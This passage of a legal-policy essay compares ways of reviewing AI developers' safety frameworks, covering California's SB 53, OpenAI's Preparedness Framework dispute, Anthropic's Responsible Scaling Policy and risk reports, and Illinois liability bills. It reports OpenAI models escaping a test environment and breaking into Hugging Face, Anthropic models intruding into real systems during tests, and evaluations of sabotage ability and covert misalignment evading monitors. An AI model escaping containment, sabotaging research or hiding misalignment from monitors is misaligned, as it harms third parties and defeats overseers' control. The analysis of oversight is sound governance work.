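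The defence does not cover a failure to comply. It appears in subdivision (e) of section 22757.12, which deals with misleading statements, and begins "This subdivision does not apply". The duty to comply with the framework is in subdivision (a), which has no such exception, and the penalty section lists misleading statements and failure to comply as separate violations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also described the defence, one of several changes that responded to the bill's opponents, as a limit on the ban on false or misleading statements.

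Suppose Larch had published its limit of two, and an analyst mistakenly reported a result of 2.1 as 1.9. Larch releases the model and announces that it kept to its framework. The announcement is false, but Larch has a defence if it made it honestly and on reasonable grounds. It has no equivalent defence for releasing the model in breach of its framework. The attorney general might decide not to sue, or a court might set a low penalty, though the Act bases the amount on the severity of the violation, not on the developer's honesty.

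Even for statements, the test is stricter than the business judgment rule because a statement must be reasonable, not just rational.

### The clause OpenAI called ambiguous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A table lists the threshold, risk and safeguards for each level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Before "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, the table calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which Appendix C.2 describes. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative, for example by deceiving its developer or sabotaging research.

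The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI had already responded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model on 5 February. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

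The table gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column on risks, which describes how a model with both abilities could get around the company's controls. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and that risk is the only one in the row that clearly calls for safeguards against misalignment.

But the requirement itself has no condition attached, and at least one outside reader had read it that way. An April 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear.

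Appendix C.2 is stronger evidence against OpenAI. It lists five claims the company can use to show that the risk from a misaligned model is low enough. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, as shown by evaluations of long-range autonomy. If the requirement applied only to models that already had long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use that claim to meet it. The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the document better.

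The practical difference between the two readings is what OpenAI had to prove. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could go without the safeguards only if evaluations showed that the model lacked autonomy, while on OpenAI's own reading it could go without them unless it found autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and was using substitutes, such as a public test of how well models work at a computer's command line. It also accepted that its monitoring of internal use, which did not check actions as they happened, would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

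Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has taken no public position on which reading is right. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Later that month he said the office was "beefing up" its AI expertise (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In September he opened an investigation of OpenAI over a different incident, which took place in July (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, relaying Politico). At the end of September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). No public case over GPT-5.3-Codex has followed.

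### The same release under text, substance and process review

A text reviewer would first need to know which document was binding. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. It is less clear which document was binding in February, although OpenAI's public defence concerned the meaning of the Preparedness Framework, not its legal status. If the Preparedness Framework was binding, a text reviewer would probably find a breach, but would first have to establish that OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale. That seems likely, since OpenAI described its monitoring of internal Codex use as a large-scale system.

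The reviewer would also need a rule for reading unclear wording in a framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to read an unclear penalty in favour of whoever would have to pay. Either rule could apply to a safety framework, because the developer writes it and the state can fine the developer for breaking it. Reading it against the developer makes more sense, since the developer could have written it clearly.

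In a substance review, the wording would not matter. The reviewer would ask whether it was reasonable to use this model inside OpenAI without stronger safeguards, and the evidence in the system card is mixed. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found little deceptive behaviour, but it also found that the model was good at sabotaging other models when told to, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for the previous Codex model, but it solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.

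Apollo warned that the model's improvement might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. A reviewer after July would also have to avoid hindsight bias, because the models in that incident were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

A process reviewer would want answers to four questions:

- **When did OpenAI adopt the narrower reading?** "Recently" could mean before it rated the model High or after it found that the safeguards were not ready. The later date would suggest that it chose the reading to suit the release.
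- **Who approved it?** Under the framework, a panel of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI says the group's judgment confirmed that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. That is different from approving a new reading of the rule.
- **What evidence on autonomy did they have?** Some of it pointed the other way. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of work.
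- **Did anyone object, and is there a record?** The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be a file to inspect.

The reviewer should also compare how OpenAI handled two uncertainties in the same release. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. But it treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. There may be a good reason for the difference, but someone should have written it down before the release.

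The narrower reading was also cheaper. When OpenAI expanded its monitoring of internal models in August, it estimated that the monitored work would need roughly 20% more computing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI would still probably pass a gross negligence test on the public evidence. Two outside firms and two government institutes tested the model, an internal panel reviewed the evidence, and the company published its own doubts. Trans Union's directors did nothing comparable. So a reviewer applying Delaware's standard might well excuse a release that a reviewer applying the framework's text would find in breach. The best argument against OpenAI is the timing. The Midas Project says OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and SB 53 would have required only that it publish the new wording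 with a justification.

### Had OpenAI's models reached Critical?

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a stronger model that the company had not released. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level.

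A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

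Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. He conceded that "all severity levels" left room for argument, because the flaws used in July might not have included the most serious kind. The threshold is fairly concrete for a safety framework, but a lawyer could also dispute the words "many", "hardened" and "novel".

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It gave no reasons and did not mention the unreleased model separately. A process reviewer would want to know whether anyone had reassessed the two models after the incident or whether OpenAI was repeating an earlier rating.

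In the same post, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the incident. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, the first model it had rated so highly, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The company had stopped some training for two weeks after the July incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August.

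Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends partly on when the promise took effect. If it took effect on 7 August, pausing only some of the work on Astra seems to fall short of a halt, unless OpenAI had already specified the necessary safeguards. If it took effect only when OpenAI confirmed the rating, OpenAI already had its safeguards ready. A developer can therefore control when its own obligations begin if it is the one that decides when a model has crossed a threshold.

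California could have done little about a breach in either case. By July, the Frontier Governance Framework was OpenAI's legal document. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but OpenAI left out both the promise to halt development and the clause at the centre of the February dispute. OpenAI instead promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, unless further measures reduce that risk enough. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has a looser document for the law and a stricter voluntary one. A lawyer could argue that the stricter one still counts, because OpenAI wrote in the legal document that the two together set out its practices. However, OpenAI (2026) also described the stricter one as including practices that go beyond the law.

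The incident itself also fell outside SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the incidents that developers must report to the state involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, because legislators narrowed several categories to cases of actual harm. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

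### Can good process excuse crossing a clear line?

Suppose Larch has published its limit of two and a well-run trial gives 2.1. The chief executive has no bonus at stake, reads all the results, listens to the objectors and concludes that the model is safe to release. SB 53 provides no defence for releasing it on that basis, and the business judgment rule does not cover a knowing breach of the law.

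This seems right even if the meeting was excellent. Larch chose its limit when no launch depended on it, but held the meeting when a launch did. If the company has since learned that a limit of two is too strict, it can amend the framework, publish its reasons and then release the model. The Act's 30-day period weakens this safeguard, because a developer might change its framework, release a model and publish its reasons a month later. Requiring publication before the release would solve the problem.

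An honest mistake about the facts is different. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, not what a particular test found. If Larch worded its limit that way, a careful trial might give 1.8 and a larger one, months later, might show the true figure was 2.3. Larch would have broken its framework without being careless, and a fine would give it no useful reason to act differently next time. Legislators could extend the defence for honest and reasonable statements to cover honest and reasonable measurement errors, while still penalising developers that knew they had exceeded their limits.

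In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI knew which safeguards it had in place but disagreed with its critics about what it had promised, so the dispute fits neither description. If its misreading was honest, that is a reason for a smaller penalty. It should not be a complete defence, because developers would then have even more to gain from ambiguous wording.

### New York's deleted ban and Europe's own tests

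New York came close to adopting a rule that did not depend on a developer's promises. Its RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court applying that rule could have ignored the developer's framework, but it would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable, probably after something had gone wrong.

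Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and appear to have removed the ban. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted in New York, California and Illinois as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the Commission needs to investigate a large-scale risk. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable power to test a model.

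If the Commission had held these powers in February, it could have run its own tests of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. That would have brought it closer to the accuracy that Engert and Goldlücke think a court needs before it reviews the merits of a decision. The Commission might not have learned much more than OpenAI, which knew the model best and still had no robust test, but its evaluators would have had no stake in launching the model.

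## Anthropic's change from fixed thresholds to reasoned risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to depend less on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Earlier versions set these thresholds in advance and named the safeguards each one required. The new version keeps some thresholds, but mostly commits Anthropic to assessing its risks regularly and publishing its reasons for going ahead.

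### How the policy changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. In an assessment for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund wrote that the policy implied Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A footnote allowed exceptions, at first only in an "extreme emergency" and later if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

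Anthropic began loosening the policy long before 2026. In October 2024 it reported several small breaches of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic prompting techniques that bring out a model's full ability, and in one domain the tests could not establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. The next version extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, because rushed tests are worse and nobody could measure the margin reliably. Still, it responded to the lapses by loosening some of the exact promises that had made them easy to find. It faced no fine, because California's SB 53 did not take effect until more than a year later.

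Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. It now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
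|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Implied pause, with an escape clause | No implied pause | No implied pause, but Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | AI can replace all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress |
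| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Compulsory if a model is "highly capable" and the report is heavily redacted | Also compulsory if Anthropic's trust requests it |

Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. One is a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments", though they can be quite specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a plan to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for bypassing the company's chemical and biological safeguards. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to try to bypass them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and in October 2026 it reported that it had succeeded, though it judged the result itself.

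Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets out the procedure. Specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report and the criticism only afterwards. Both must approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already create.

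Once a year, an outside firm must check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The policy says this check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A process reviewer would find much of what Larch lacked, including named decision-makers, written reasons and a record of objections. Each report must also discuss whether past decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. The main weakness is that the chief executive, a founder with a large shareholding, usually decides before the board or the trust sees the report.

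### A more exact threshold with fewer consequences

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research became more precise after the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the entry-level-researcher threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgment than the company wanted. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept a much higher one.

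The current definition is several paragraphs long. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches double the fastest pace that developers sustained without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

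So Anthropic became more precise about this threshold once crossing it no longer implied a pause. This modestly supports the idea that Larch would publish its figure of two if missing it carried no automatic penalty. But it also supports the worry that a precise threshold does little to restrain anyone if crossing it triggers little. The pattern does not extend to biological weapons, where the policy's threshold is still whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, without a number.

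Making the threshold more precise did not end the argument either. The July revision specified that the threshold is not met if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with extensive access to private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic still decides for itself whether the threshold has been crossed, and that decision determines whether review of a heavily redacted report is compulsory.

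### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's assessment

When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, one reason it gave for the change was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Another reason was that no single company could put in place some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later models. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

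Anthropic had also expected thresholds to be clearer than they were. Its biology tests did not establish whether the risk was low or high, and longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results. When passing a threshold had burdensome consequences, the company also had a reason not to declare it passed, which is the pressure Karnofsky described.

None of these reasons concerns legal liability. The announcement mentions SB 53 only as a sign that the policy had influenced lawmakers. Anthropic was already using a separate document to comply with that law, so it had less reason to fear a fine over the old policy when it rewrote the policy.

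Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version. A pause would have shown the public that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would have the same effect. Many people had taken the old promise as binding despite the footnote, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Other companies might now weaken their own promises without adding new reports. Williams and Freund also wanted more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. They write that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" without routine outside review.

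Williams and Freund came to view the change more favorably as they compared the alternatives. They had never thought a pause likely. If Anthropic had retained its promise to pause and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. The new reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and no other developer explained its decisions about such models in a structured way. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any better ones a rival introduced, if it could do so at similar cost. On balance, Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic be honest about its constraints rather than make a promise it would not keep.

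That is a good defence of dropping the pause, but it does little to justify leaving the board out of most decisions, because asking seven directors to approve a report would not put Anthropic far behind anyone.

Anthropic could still slow down after dropping the promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced a delay of at least six weeks before the main training run for its next model, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted it. But the company chose the length of the delay and could have chosen not to delay, so a reviewer could not have used the policy to demand a delay.

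### The compliance framework and the voluntary policy

Anthropic's voluntary policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, its legal document under SB 53, differ most clearly on models that Anthropic uses internally. Such a model could sabotage research or speed up AI development before the public knows it exists.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of any model it has publicly analysed. Anthropic's next Risk Report must also cover any internal model that was doing large-scale, fully autonomous research on the date the report describes. The policy requires these reports but does not limit how much risk an internal model may pose.

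The compliance framework addresses sabotage and loss of control, and SB 53 requires it to cover internal use. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode says the framework contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If Calvin is right, Anthropic could miss its 30-day deadline without violating any part of the framework that California can enforce. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that the rewritten policy and the separate framework were both necessary for flexibility.

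A company worried about fines would probably keep its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy, but a company with other motives might do the same. Regulators define catastrophic risk differently and want different topics covered, so a single document for all of them would be awkward to keep up to date. The compliance framework is also broader in some respects, since it includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which version 3.0 of the voluntary policy leaves out. Amodei also says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed. Supporting a stronger law is a smaller concession than it seems when the company writes many of its own obligations.

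The voluntary policy is the best evidence that enforcement is not the only cause of weaker commitments. It lost its implied pause even though breaking it carried no fine, so competition and ambiguous tests can weaken a framework even without the threat of legal penalties. Showing that fear of enforcement had a larger effect would require evidence such as early drafts in which Anthropic's lawyers removed a particular promise because the state could enforce it.

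A voluntary Risk Report may still have legal consequences under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If a Risk Report seriously understated a danger, a court considering the good-faith defence would have to look at what Anthropic knew and how it prepared the report.

### What process review would have caught at Anthropic

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

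They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

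The outside firm that checks procedure each year would probably have missed the main criticism. The report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July and came out on 14 August, exactly the 30 days that the policy allows. Its limitations section acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and might notice tests more often. If the right people drafted, criticised and approved the report, Anthropic followed its procedure. Admitting that a test may be unreliable makes the report more honest but does not improve the test.

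A reviewer applying Delaware's approach would ask more questions and find more problems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the lapses that Anthropic's report covers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, points to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous content, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. In both cases, as at Blue Bell, bad news did not reach the people in charge. A reviewer with the logs could find these failures by comparing the safeguards Anthropic had described with the ones it was running.

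Preparing records for an outside reviewer can also expose a failure before the reviewer reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission while assembling files for METR, and then found a fourth incident.

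The same reviewer would notice that METR's criticism came out two months after Anthropic published its report. Like the Trans Union board's careful meeting in January, it came too late to inform the original decision. The withheld examples are harder to classify. They matter a great deal to outside readers, but omitting them from the public version would not make the decision itself uninformed, because the chief executive, the board and the trust were all due to receive the full report.

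Process review helps least with the question that worried METR most: whether Anthropic's methods could detect a dangerous model. Suppose a new model has a 4% chance of being seriously misaligned, and the tests expose half of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of misalignment is still about 2%. If a misaligned model with limited capabilities has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is about 0.02%. Now suppose a later model is capable enough to raise that 1% to 50%. With the same tests, meetings and signatures, the overall risk would be about 1%, fifty times higher, and a reviewer who looked only at the procedure would see no difference.

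A good process reviewer could narrow this gap by asking whether anyone had estimated how often the tests would miss a misaligned model, and whether the chief executive had seen the estimate. It would be a serious defect in the process if nobody had tried to estimate this. But if the estimate was about half the time and the chief executive went ahead anyway, a deferential reviewer would have to accept the decision unless it was irrational. Anthropic would easily pass a gross negligence test, given its 186-page report and several rounds of criticism.

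METR examined whether the evidence supported the conclusion, which Delaware courts mostly avoid doing. It had done the same in May, when METR (2026) found that the previous report's section on automated research did not adequately support its claim of low risk. METR then published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. This was a limited review of substance, because METR had to decide only whether Anthropic had shown the risks to be as low as it said, not whether a model's benefits justified them.

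The value of such a review depends on who does it. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. When the policy requires an outside review, it bars reviewers who have a financial stake in Anthropic or whose family members, partners or housemates work there, but not those whose friends do.

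METR's published criticism suggests that these ties did not make it uncritical, especially as Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. Anthropic removed nothing from that review. For the November review, Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could say whether anything had been redacted and whether it was important to METR's findings. A regulator relying on such reviews should insist that the reviewer has at least this right to disclose redactions, because nobody outside the two organisations would know about a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

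## The Illinois proposal to shield developers from suits by victims

In February 2026, an Illinois state senator introduced SB 3444, a bill to protect AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. A developer that had published a safety protocol would not have been liable for mass deaths unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill stalled, but it would have protected the company itself from suits by strangers it had injured, which the business judgment rule does not do.

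### The harms, the shield and the ways to qualify

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, covers "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. A model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

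Smaller harms stay under ordinary law, so, oddly, a developer may owe less when an attack injures more people. Suppose an attack using Larch's model seriously injures 99 people, each with a claim worth $5 million. Larch could owe $495 million. If the attack seriously injures one more person, the shield applies and Larch may owe nothing.

To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed that protocol before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. The protocol is a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, safeguards, cybersecurity and monitoring. The developer sets its own risk thresholds and need only give an "illustrative summary" of what it may do when a model reaches one. Larch's promise about models that "significantly help" novices would be enough. The transparency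 report names the model and summarises the test results and the steps taken to address risks. The developer may redact both documents to protect security or trade secrets.

The strictest condition, which the bill's official synopsis omits, is the duty to follow the protocol. This amounts to text review, but a developer that broke its protocol before a launch could lose its protection against billions of dollars in claims. That gives developers a much stronger reason to word their protocols vaguely than California's fines do. But the duty ends at release. Larch could promise to monitor conversations for weapons requests, stop monitoring a month after the launch, and keep its protection, unless stopping was itself reckless.

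A developer could also qualify in easier ways:

- If it does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk between the new model and one it has already evaluated, it need not publish a protocol or report for the new one.
- If it already has a broadly similar protocol, it can agree to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act.
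- With such a protocol, it can instead sign an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. The agency does not have to conclude that they are safe.
- It can comply with another state's substantially similar framework law.

The second and third routes are loosely drafted. A developer that takes either one is "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection that contains the shield, including the condition about recklessness. A reckless developer could therefore argue that the shield still protects it, though a court would probably disagree.

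### Why the shield is weaker than the business judgment rule

Directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they were grossly negligent in informing themselves or had a conflict of interest. SB 3444 includes neither condition. Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. Delaware courts sometimes define gross negligence in similar language, so the two may be closer than they sound. The rules differ more in what a reviewer would have to examine.

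Suppose Larch publishes its protocol, follows it, and reports the result of 1.8. An attack then kills 200 people. A court applying Delaware's test would ask about the missing margin of error, the unanswered request for three more weeks and any bonus tied to the launch date. Under SB 3444, the bonus would matter only as evidence of motive. The chief executive's ignorance of the margin of error would help the company, because it is hard to consciously disregard something one never saw. The victims would have to argue that the company knew whatever the head of testing knew.

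Delaware's oversight duty partly corrects for that kind of ignorance, but SB 3444 contains nothing similar. Publication is a poor substitute, because a court can learn from a published report what the company disclosed, but the chief executive may have read much less.

### OpenAI's support and the law Illinois passed

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while getting the technology to people and businesses. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for the bill, warning against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and calling for a federal framework. The bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

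Anthropic opposed the proposal as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also reports objections from two law professors. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, said developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

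In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the liability shield. She said the company had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been "silent" on the shield. That explanation is hard to accept, because SB 3444 required a published protocol only from developers who wanted the shield, and the bill contained very little else to support.

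The Illinois General Assembly's page for *SB3444* (2026) lists three extensions of the bill's deadline and no vote. The Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* explains that the whistleblower rules and a duty to file a disclosure statement start when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later.

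The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of California's SB 53, including developers' duty to follow their own frameworks and the good-faith defence that covers only misstatements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The annual audit goes further than anything in SB 53. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must describe and explain any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

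This combines text review with some process review. An auditor at Larch could report that the head of testing had no power to delay a launch, which would be useful to know before an accident. But the developer chooses the auditor, who does not have to say whether any release was safe enough.

Victims cannot sue for a violation of the Illinois law itself, but the law expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. They can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and could probably use as evidence a developer's breach of its framework or an audit that criticized the developer. Under SB 3444, they would first have had to overcome the bill's liability shield.

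### Deference when the injured are outsiders

The business judgment rule ordinarily does not protect a company that injures an outsider. In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a well-informed board with no conflict of interest may still have authorised too little care. Suppose a railway's directors study a report on brakes for six months and vote to keep the old ones. Shareholders who sue over that decision will probably lose, but passengers hurt in a crash may well win. The railway can use the directors' careful deliberation as evidence, but the court does not have to defer to their decision.

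Most of the reasons for deferring to directors depend on shareholders being able to vote on who runs the company, sell their shares, and offset a loss with gains on other investments. Somebody infected by an engineered virus had none of these protections against Larch's decisions.

Shareholders also receive the gains. Suppose that in the earlier example, where a project has a 60% chance of making $500 million and a 40% chance of losing $300 million, the loss falls on strangers instead. The company expects to gain $300 million and the strangers to lose $120 million, so the project is still worth $180 million overall. But the company would also go ahead if the chance of success were only 10%, even though it would then expect to gain $50 million while the strangers expected to lose $270 million. If courts deferred to the company in both cases, the strangers could not stop the second project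 or make the company pay for their losses.

Outsiders also benefit from AI. A model that speeds up medical research, for example, could save people who have never heard of its developer. But the victims of an attack get no larger share of those benefits than anyone else, so the benefits are a poor reason to leave victims with the whole loss, though they are a good reason not to make developers too timid.

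The concern that liability will deter good directors is also weaker here, because victims usually sue the company, and a large developer could absorb a judgment that would ruin an executive.

The concerns about courts also apply to suits by victims. Judges know no more about testing AI models in these cases than in shareholder suits, hindsight bias is likely to be worse after mass deaths than after a bad merger, and a jury would often decide the claim.

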